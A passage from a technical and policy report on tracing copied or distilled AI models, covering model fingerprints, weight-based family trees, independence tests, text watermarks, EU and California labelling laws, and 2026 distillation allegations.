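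Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose encryption multiplies every number by a secret key, 7. Someone who sees only 21 and 35 can add them and return 56. The person with the key divides by 7 and gets 8, the sum of the original 3 and 5. Real schemes are much harder to break and also support multiplication, so they can carry out most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

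A developer could publish a model's weights in this encrypted form and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send each prompt to the developer for encryption. The developer would also have to decrypt the answers, since a user with the decryption key could decrypt the weights. The weights would stay secret as long as the key did, although users could still distil the model from its answers.

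Casper and colleagues report that current systems can practically handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Today's leading models are far larger. Compared with a 50-million-parameter model, VaultGemma, itself a small model, is 20 times the size, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 56,000 times the size.

Casper and colleagues concede that none of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They reply that the arrangements can serve as steps before full release, when the developer can still observe problems and change its plans. This answers the objection only if the developer later publishes the weights. Until then, users lack much of what they want from open models. A hospital that used a split or encrypted model, for example, would have to send out its patients' records, or numbers derived from them, and the developer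 could stop the service at any time.

Releasing only part of a model, or a locked copy, also does not show all the risks of full release. Recipients cannot freely fine-tune the model, so the trial would not show how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A developer who wants to know that before publishing has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

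## Tracing copied and modified models

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies of a published model, and most uploaders do not name the parent of an altered one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the roughly 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face specified a parent. Without a matching hash or a named parent, the evidence has to come from the model itself, either from a mark the developer planted before release or from traces that training left by accident.

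### Planted marks

A developer can plant a fingerprint by fine-tuning the model to give a secret response to a secret input, such as an odd word after a meaningless string of characters. An unrelated model would almost never produce that response, so the developer can test a suspicious service by sending it the input, without seeing the weights.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantisation and that most of the marked models kept them almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two other datasets. A fingerprint that survives one kind of change may not survive another. For example, *CTCC* (2025) found that an older scheme, ProFLingo, held up better under fine-tuning and merging than under pruning.

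Merging a marked model with an unmarked one dilutes the mark. Suppose planting the fingerprint changed a weight from *w* to *w* + *d*, and someone merges the marked model with another fine-tuned version of the same original, in which that weight is *w* + *e*. If the marked model's share is *t*, the merged weight is *w* + *td* + (1 − *t*)*e*, so at a share of 10% only a tenth of *d* remains. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) therefore tests its fingerprints at shares from 10% to 90%. If the publisher of the original model had planted the mark before release, both models would carry it and merging them would not dilute it.

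The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights. In a simple version, the developer randomly generates a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, scales it down and adds it to the weights. To test a suspect model, the developer multiplies each of its weights by the matching number in the list and adds up the products. In an unrelated model the products mostly cancel out, but in a marked model the pattern adds a small positive amount to each product. If the pattern is 1% as large as a typical weight, a million weights give a total about ten standard deviations above what chance would produce. Casper and colleagues report that one weight-based method resists removal well but remains vulnerable to distillation and to several alterations combined.

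Planted marks are much less reliable against someone who wants to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest company serving a copied model. They completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. Marks also protect only models whose developers planted them in advance. Casper and colleagues found no mention of ways to trace copies in the reports on six image and video models often used for deepfakes. Developers may have good reason to keep fingerprints secret, so these omissions are weak evidence that none exist.

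### Family trees from weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used this to reconstruct families of models without documentation. They measured the distance between two models by taking the square root of the summed squared differences between matching weights in each layer, then averaging the results over all layers. In a family of 21 models spanning three levels, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

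Distance shows that two models are related but not which came first. To find the direction, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. It divides the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the square of the average squared deviation. Ten weights made up of five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1, while nine 0s and a single 10 have a kurtosis of about 8.1. They found that kurtosis rises during general training and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so among closely related fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis is probably the ancestor. Their software searches for the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance, and penalises links that point the wrong way.

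The method requires the user to know which kind of training each model had. It also assumes that related models share an architecture and that each has only one parent, so it can't place a merged model, which has more than one. Comparing every pair among two million models would take about two trillion comparisons, although sorting the models by architecture first would remove most of those comparisons.

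### Testing whether two models are independent

To judge whether two models are suspiciously similar, an investigator needs to know how far apart unrelated models tend to be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) shows how to calculate this from the two models alone. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small computing elements whose order is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's outputs, and training that starts from random weights was equally likely to produce any order.

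The test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures the distance to the other model each time. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. If one descends from the other, each unit still resembles its counterpart, so the original order fits far better than any shuffled one. The result is a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well. It is valid whatever data the two models trained on.

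With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also built a faster test. It matches each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether the matched units are in the same order. They compared all 210 pairs of models from a set of 21 with the same architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.54 and 0.57.

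Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not link them. This is a strong result because similar training data makes unrelated models behave alike, which misleads many other methods.

Reordering the units of a copied model can defeat the simple test. A second version aligns the units first and also works across different architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and it still recognised a derivative after the researchers had retrained single layers from scratch. Its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they were as expected on the 141 independent pairs.

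### Tests that need only the model's answers

A company that offers a copied model as an online service does not reveal its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare the models' answers instead. They send the same prompts to the suspected copy, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and record the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".

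Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. If its true rate of agreement with both were the same, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 100,000. The suspect must agree significantly more with the possible parent than with every control, and the threshold is stricter when there are more controls. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. Poorly chosen controls can make the test wrong. For example, two independent medical models may agree far more with each other than with general-purpose controls, so the test could mistake one for a derivative of the other.

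In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) trace copied models by looking for shared mistakes, because good models tend to give the same correct answers even when they are unrelated. They use 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model answers confidently but wrongly, and on which unrelated models rarely pick the same wrong option. They repeat each question with the options in different orders, so that a habit of choosing "A" does not count as a match.

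On 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4% under the same conditions. Much of that gap came from formatting, because the comparison often queried the original model with plain text and the suspect with chat formatting. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text for both, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best rival 81.6%. In that setting, Nikolić's test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones overall (0.988 against 0.965, where 1 is perfect).

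A developer with a record of its training run can use stronger evidence. Models remember recent training data slightly better than older data, so Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to text that the original model saw later in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities should not correlate with that order. The correlation for a copied model is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but detectable with enough text. They tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. For three of the weakest results, the fine-tuning that weakened the evidence had also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

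### False alarms among millions of models

Suppose a test wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models, and a developer runs it on two million models, 500 of which are real derivatives. If the test finds 90% of the derivatives, it will correctly flag 450 models and wrongly flag about 2,000, so about four in five flagged models will be unrelated. Nikolić and colleagues' precision of 90–95% would not hold in such a search, because real derivatives made up most of the models in their larger benchmark.

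Published error rates are also seldom precise enough for a search on this scale. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false alarm rate means about seven false alarms. A 0.1% rate would mean less than one, and measuring it reliably would take thousands more pairs.

Some methods wrongly match unrelated models much more than 0.1% of the time. Several of them compare models' internal activity while the models process the same texts. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, REEF, which treats a similarity below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. All the unrelated pairs they tested scored above 0.5. This was partly due to a statistical bias that gave even random numbers a similarity of 0.976, but correcting the bias did not solve the problem. After the correction, one Qwen model still resembled an unrelated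 Qwen model (0.685) more than its own instruction-following version (0.674). Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the activity changes from layer to layer. They report that this reliably separates model families, but other researchers have yet to confirm it.

Using two tests in sequence reduces false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of unrelated models, and their errors were independent, only about two of the two million unrelated models would be flagged by both. But two tests based on answers may both go wrong on models with similar training data. It would be better to screen with a low-compute answers-only test and then compare the weights of the flagged models. With the independence test of Zhu and colleagues, a developer could demand a p-value below one in a billion and expect almost no false alarms. The second step requires the suspect's weights.

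### Tests for a dataset and proof of training

Membership inference is a test of whether a model was trained on a particular record, and its results are usually unreliable. The owner of a large dataset can combine weak evidence from many records. In dataset inference, as Kuditipudi and colleagues describe it, the owner publishes most of the data and keeps a random sample secret. A model that predicts the published records better than the secret ones was probably trained on the published data.

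Suppose the owner makes 10,000 pairs of records, publishing one record in each pair and keeping the other secret. A model that never saw the data should give the published record a higher probability than the secret one in about 5,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 50. If a model does so in 5,200 pairs, the result is four standard deviations above chance, even though a single pair would be almost no evidence. The unpublished records have to stay secret because a developer who obtained them could train on them too and remove the difference. Few owners can use this method unless they planned for it. A newspaper that has already published its whole archive has no comparable articles to hold back, and a novelist with one book has too little text.

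When a developer has published both the training data and the order in which it was used, outsiders can check the developer's claims about training. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one Pythia model, documented as trained on deduplicated data, was almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Developers who want to keep their data private could publish the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

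Tracing also helps dataset owners, because derivatives inherit their parent's training history. If a publisher shows that a base model was trained on its articles, it can use family trees to find other models descended from that model.

In proof of training, the developer first publishes a short string, similar to a hash, that commits it to a particular dataset without revealing the contents. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic file that lets others verify that a stated procedure, run on that dataset, produced the weights. A developer could use such a proof to show that it had left out a certain kind of harmful data.

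The proof has to cover the arithmetic of the entire training run. Casper and colleagues say this takes a prohibitive amount of computation for runs with trillions of data points and billions of parameters. Current methods also work mainly for simple properties, such as whether the training included particular data, and cannot easily cover safety training that depends on human judgement.

### What defeats each method

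| Method | Merging several parents | Distillation into a new architecture | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted response | Dilutes the mark unless every parent carries it | Can remove it | Defeated ten recent schemes |
| Pattern in the weights | Dilutes it in the same way | Removes it, because the weights are new | Combined alterations can defeat it |
| Family tree | Has no place for a second parent | Cannot compare different architectures | Reordering units hides the relationship |
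| Independence test | Does not show each parent's share | Treats the models as independent | Defeats the simple version; the robust one withstood the attempts made |
| Answers only | Included in Stemma's benchmark, with other changes | Some distilled models in Stemma's benchmark | Not tested |
| Training order | Worked on averages of fine-tuned versions | Not tested | Heavy damage to the model can hide the link |

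Distillation is the hardest case to trace because a distilled model can start from its own random weights and learn only from another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent. A developer whose terms forbid distillation would disagree, and would need evidence from the outputs to prove distillation.

### What tracing can support

In a licence dispute, tracing can show that a product contains someone's model. Meta, for example, requires products based on Llama 3 to state that they are "Built with Meta Llama 3". If a company omits the notice and denies using Llama, Meta could test its service's answers. If a court then ordered the company to hand over the weights, Meta could run an independence test on them. If the test rejected independence, that would be strong evidence that the model descends from Llama, but it would not show who made the copy or whether they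 had accepted the licence. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on Stemma's scores alone, and recommend considering them alongside licences and development records.

Incident investigators often have far fewer models to check. Suppose a bank learns that a base model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, and wants to know which of its 200 internal models descend from it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would expect 0.2 false alarms. Missed derivatives are the bigger worry, since a test that finds 80–90% of them misses one or two in ten. The bank should therefore also check its development records and compare the models' weights, which it already holds.

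Sometimes investigators have only text, such as posts from a suspected propaganda account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two methods for comparing text with the order of a model's training data. The first needed several hundred thousand tokens, while the second needed only a few hundred but involves retraining copies of the model on the last part of its data in a different order. When they tried the second method on OLMo 2 7B with 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. Such results might justify a closer look at the account, but the method is too unreliable to prove which model wrote the posts.

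Researchers who study how models spread can tolerate errors about individual models if they know the error rates. In the example with two million models, they could subtract the 2,000 expected false alarms from the 2,450 flagged models and divide the remaining 450 by the detection rate of 0.9 to get the correct total of 500 derivatives. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If they assumed 0.12% instead of 0.1%, they would subtract 2,400 and estimate only about 56 derivatives.

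All of these tests need a file to examine, a service to query or text to analyse. A fraudster who runs a copied model on a private computer may provide none of these. A developer who finds a copy still has to persuade its holder, a hosting platform or a court to act.

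## Marking model outputs and controlling their reuse in training

Investigators can rarely tell which model wrote a passage of only a few hundred words. A developer can make this much easier by adding an output watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, as the model writes. The same pattern can help show that someone trained another model on the text.

### How a text watermark works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adds an operation before the pick. A random number generator, started from the previous token and a secret key, splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. Because the lists depend on the previous token,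 a word that is green in one place may be red in the next sentence, and readers are unlikely to notice the watermark.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If "quick" and "fast" are equally likely and only "quick" is green, the software picks "quick" 88% of the time. But if "Obama" has a 99% probability after "Barack" and happens to be red, its probability falls only to about 93%. The watermark therefore comes mainly from places where several words would fit.

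Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens, without running the model. If a text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary and 130 of 200 tokens are green. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.07, so *z* is 30 / 7.07, about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* exceeds 4, which takes 129 green tokens out of 200. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass that threshold by chance, so a school system that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag about 30.

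In one test, 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, usually because the model was reproducing memorised text. The watermark is therefore weakest on memorised passages, the ones a novelist would most like to trace.

Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times gains fifty green tokens. Detectors can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once. Light editing does not remove the mark from a long text. In a stricter version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can turn at most 400 of them red. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a *z* of 6.3.

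### Putting the watermark in the weights

This kind of watermarking happens in the software that picks tokens, outside the weights. A company that runs a closed service controls that software, but someone who downloads an open model chooses their own and can leave out the watermarking step. For a watermark to remain after the model is downloaded, it has to be in the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked text.

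*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main ways to watermark an open model. In watermark distillation, a developer trains a copy of the model to imitate the original while the original's watermarking software is on. The copy learns to favour green tokens without that software, and the usual detector works on its text. Weight editing takes less computation because it needs no training. GaussMark, for example, adds a small secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights, and its detector tests whether a text fits that pattern better than chance would allow. Another editing scheme adds the noise in a component that no prominent open model has, so a user can disable the watermark by removing that component.

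They then changed the marked models in the ways ordinary users do. The table shows how many texts from Llama 2 7B the detector still recognised at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text.

| Change to the marked model | Watermark distillation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
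| Merged, with 90% from the original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Each figure rests on 100 texts, so differences of a few points are not meaningful and 4% is no better than guessing, but the overall pattern is clear. Quantisation and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including the watermark, while fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model to write like unmarked text. Casper and colleagues cite this study for the claim that quantisation and pruning can also make watermarks undetectable, but it found that nearly every scheme survived both.

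The fine-tuning figures may overstate how well the watermark survives, because the test texts were general news prose, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermark fades faster in text on the subject of the fine-tuning. A company that adapts a watermarked model to answer legal questions would lose most of the watermark in its legal answers, which are the ones it publishes.

More exposure to the watermark during training helps it survive fine-tuning. In a small experiment with a GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark over about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate caught 48% of texts from the standard version and 91% from the model trained on watermarked predictions from the start. On web text the gain was much smaller, from 47% to 57%. Training a large model this way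 would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the GPT-2 result would carry over to larger models.

### Newer schemes

Two studies from 2026 improve on these results. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into token scores. The altered layer picks one of a fixed set of green lists based on the meaning of the text so far, and raises the scores of the tokens on that list. A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning, so it tends to lead to the same list. After another model had paraphrased text from a marked Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 91% of the texts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 60% for watermark distillation.

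OpenStamp also survived quantisation. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, the detector caught every news text but only 70% of the answers to instructions. An attacker could wipe the altered layer and train a new one. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens, the model's text remained far less natural than before the attack, but a well-funded attacker could train for longer.

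OpenStamp's detector compares how probable a text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model. The developer must keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had both the original and the marked layer could subtract one from the other and obtain the watermark. A developer therefore cannot use OpenStamp on a model whose original weights are already public, and outsiders must rely on the developer's detection service to check a text. The detection score also has no fixed error rate, because its normal value depends on who wrote the text.

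*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that helps watermarks survive merging, which users have applied to more than 40,000 models shared on Hugging Face. At each training step, the method temporarily merges the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the marked model so that the merged one still writes watermarked text. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The method also worked in the more realistic case where someone merges two fine-tuned versions of the same marked release. It did not make the model noticeably worse or the watermark stronger before merging.

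Fine-tuning remains the larger problem. In the same experiments, fine-tuning alone cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the topic of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other topics. The new method recovers some of this loss when users merge the fine-tuned models, but many users never merge models. The tested models had at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers expect the method to work on larger models but have not shown this.

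Users of open image models can also remove or weaken watermarks. The software published with Stable Diffusion added an invisible mark to each image after generating it, but a user could stop this by deleting one line of code. Developers can instead train the mark into the decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, but a user can fine-tune the decoder to weaken the mark or replace the decoder with an unmarked one from an earlier release. Some companies also attach a signed record of origin to each image file, but a screenshot of the image does not include the record.

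### Labelling law in the European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported. Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the outputs in a form that machines can read and detect, as far as technically feasible. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

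Providers with systems already on the market got more time to meet the marking duty. In June, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Omnibus, a package of amendments then under discussion, might give them until 2 December 2026. The package became law in July, and on that timetable the duty now covers older systems too.

A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June, describes how to comply. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* reports that the drafters concluded no single technique is good enough today, so signatories must combine at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content). They are also expected to offer the public tools for checking content. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in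 the European Union* adds that one layer is enough for free-form text that cannot carry metadata, and that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their marks interoperable. Forensic detection looks for natural signs of machine writing instead of a planted mark. The code made it optional because the drafters considered it too immature.

On 8 July the Commission judged the code adequate for showing compliance, although signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*. Closed developers have begun to respond. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

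How Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open models depends mainly on the distinction between a model and a system. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules but not from Article 50. The marking duty falls on whoever provides the system, and weights alone are only a model. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code applies to systems, and that companies which supply models separately may sign it voluntarily and are encouraged to build in marking. A company that runs a public chatbot on Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has to mark its answers, and can do so with Kirchenbauer's method in its own software. Moonshot AI does not take on this duty just by publishing the weights. Many developers both publish weights and run chat services, and those services must comply even if the downloadable models have no built-in marking.

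### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law has applied since 2 August 2026, after legislators postponed it by seven months. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The provider must embed a hidden disclosure in each file, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

The provider must also require anyone who licenses the system to keep its ability to add disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A closed provider can also cut off the licensee's access, but the publisher of an open image model can only revoke the licence, and the licensee's copy will keep working.

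A 2025 amendment tries to address this through the platforms. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that does not add the required disclosures. This could affect Hugging Face more than any rule for developers would, because the site hosts thousands of modified image models that have no responsive publisher. It is less clear how the rule applies to bare weights. A model that relies on separate software for its disclosures does not add any itself, and a platform may not know what software its visitors use, so much will depend on how courts read "knowingly".

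### Can anyone enforce watermarking on open models?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that governments cannot enforce watermarking duties on open models. De Gregorio makes the slightly narrower argument that duties on the model are hard to enforce robustly because users can remove or bypass the watermark, and that lawmakers should place the duties on applications and systems instead. The EU code largely does this.

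Watermarks do little to stop someone who wants to hide the origin of a text. A propagandist can fine-tune a watermarked model for a few hundred steps, have another model paraphrase its output, or download one of the many open models that have no watermark. Even if every developer watermarked its next release, the unmarked models already in circulation would remain usable for years.

Enforcement against publishers and commercial services is more realistic. A regulator could order a developer to put a watermark in a model's weights, then check compliance by downloading the model and testing its text. This is easier than inspecting a closed service. Regulators can also identify the companies that host the largest models. Many people only quantise a model, and watermarks survive that well. A student who runs a quantised copy on a laptop would hand in watermarked essays unless she took some trouble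 to avoid it.

A duty of this kind would help identify careless or ordinary use but would give almost no protection against deliberate deception. It would also give credibility to people who remove watermarks if teachers or editors came to assume that unmarked text was written by a person. The EU code's requirement to offer detection tools makes this risk worse in one way, since a forger can use a public detector to confirm that a paraphrase has removed the watermark.

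### How distillation works

Developers also use model outputs for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "river", 30% "stream" and 10% "lake". Someone who receives only text sees one of these words and trains the student to make it more likely, so the student needs many examples to learn the proportions. With the teacher's weights, a developer can see all three probabilities and train the student to match them.

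The usual measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. If the teacher gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the sum is 0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.5), or about 0.088. It is zero when the two models agree, and training reduces it at every token. Open models are better teachers than closed ones of equal ability because each example includes the teacher's full probabilities and so contains much more information.

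The student usually ends up with less knowledge than the teacher, especially of rare facts missing from the examples. But a developer that has already trained a competent model on web text may need only the teacher's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools, and distillation can supply that skill with a few hundred thousand good examples.

### Terms that forbid or allow it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their services to build competing models. These terms bind customers who accept them, but a developer who finds ChatGPT's answers on a public web page has not agreed to the terms and may not know that the text came from ChatGPT, as the Apertus team suspects happened with its own data.

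Developers of open models have moved towards allowing others to train on the models' outputs. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve any language model except Llama. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed this, provided that anyone who distributes a model trained or improved with Llama's outputs puts "Llama" at the beginning of its name. DeepSeek went further in January 2025, when it released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation.

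Meta replaced a ban it could hardly enforce with a request for credit. The new condition is not much easier to enforce, since nothing in the student's weights shows where its training text came from if a developer ignores the condition. Licence law determines whether such conditions bind people who receive the student later. The change had a large practical effect for companies that wanted to distil legally, because they could now use a strong teacher whose probabilities they could read directly.

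### Watermark traces in the student

A model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up some of that model's preference for green tokens, the tokens the watermark favors. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. It reports that, if the suspect model's weights are open, a tester can detect training on watermarked instructions with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

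The test works because a small bias becomes obvious in a large sample. Suppose the student picks green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 200 tokens would then have 102 green tokens and a *z* of about 0.3, which could easily be chance. A million tokens would have 510,000 green tokens and a *z* of 10,000 / 500, or 20. The tester can have the suspect model generate as much text as necessary. The tokens must be distinct cases, so the tester has to discard repeated sequences and any the model may have copied from the prompt.

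*A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) derives the optimal test for two cases, when the student inherits the watermark completely and when it inherits only part of it. Partial inheritance is more realistic, because developers mix a teacher's outputs with other data and often train further afterwards. If the student behaves like the watermarked models that Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned, that further training will remove much of the inherited watermark.

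A positive result shows that the student model learned from the teacher's text, but not how its developer obtained that text. Once many services watermark their answers, watermarked passages will be common on the web, and developers will collect some unintentionally when they crawl it. The size of the effect may help distinguish this from deliberate copying, since a few web pages should leave a much weaker signal than millions of purchased answers.

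Labelling law could make this form of detection more common. Closed developers have had little reason to watermark text for their own benefit, because customers might object. Now that Article 50 requires a mark, a provider that uses a secret key can also use the mark to detect distillation.

### Making outputs less useful

A provider can also withhold the most valuable part of its outputs. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and models trained on their outputs learn much more from these steps than from the answers. OpenAI has hidden the full steps since its first reasoning model in 2024 and shows customers a summary instead. This also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

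Antidistillation sampling, a more elaborate proposal from 2025, estimates how much each possible token would help a student model trained on it, and makes the provider's software less likely to pick the most helpful ones. The answers stay nearly as accurate, but the reasoning becomes worse training material. Strong settings make the text noticeably odder, and a distiller could respond by keeping the final answers and having another model rewrite the reasoning.

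A developer that publishes its weights cannot do any of this, because the user's own software selects the tokens and shows every reasoning step.

### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model, although it does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

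The average was about 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like a busy programmer's. Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The companies had not answered news agencies' requests for comment when the first reports appeared.

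The numbers also differ too much to support one conclusion about all three. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make a dataset about 14 times the size of OLMo 2's later-stage training set, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would make one about a sixth the size of OLMo 2's. DeepSeek's exchanges could improve a particular skill but would hardly explain its models' general ability.

In an April memorandum to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. The memorandum itself imposed no penalty, and using export law against distillation would raise separate questions.

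### Why open release makes the transfer permanent

Anthropic cannot take back the answers that owners of fraudulent accounts have saved, even after it closes the accounts. As long as the student model remains private, a court or a settlement could still require the distiller to delete the answers and withdraw the model.

All three accused companies publish model weights. Once a student model is public, neither a court nor the teacher's developer can take back what it learned. The people who download it have not accepted the teacher's terms and usually cannot know that those terms were broken. They can also distil the student in turn, which is easier than the first distillation because they have full access to its probabilities and often the publisher's permission.

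Training a student model on a teacher's outputs copies some of the skills the teacher had at that time. The teacher's developer will have a better model within months, so the developer's commercial loss shrinks over time. But a dangerous skill does not become safer when a newer model surpasses it, and the student may lack the teacher's filters and refusals.

Open release of a student model gives one advantage to a developer that suspects the model was trained on its outputs. If the developer had watermarked those outputs with a secret key, it could download the student, run as many tests as it liked and read the probabilities directly, without asking anyone for access.

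## Copyright and licences as means of control

A developer that has traced a copied model to its holder needs a legal right to make the holder stop. Takedown notices and most open licences rely on copyright for this. Whether a developer owns copyright in the weights it trained is a separate question from whether a novelist has rights over weights that have memorised her book. A developer could infringe the novelist's copyright and have no copyright of its own in the weights, just as someone who photocopies a novel infringes the author's copyright and gains none in the photocopy.

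### Does anyone own the weights?

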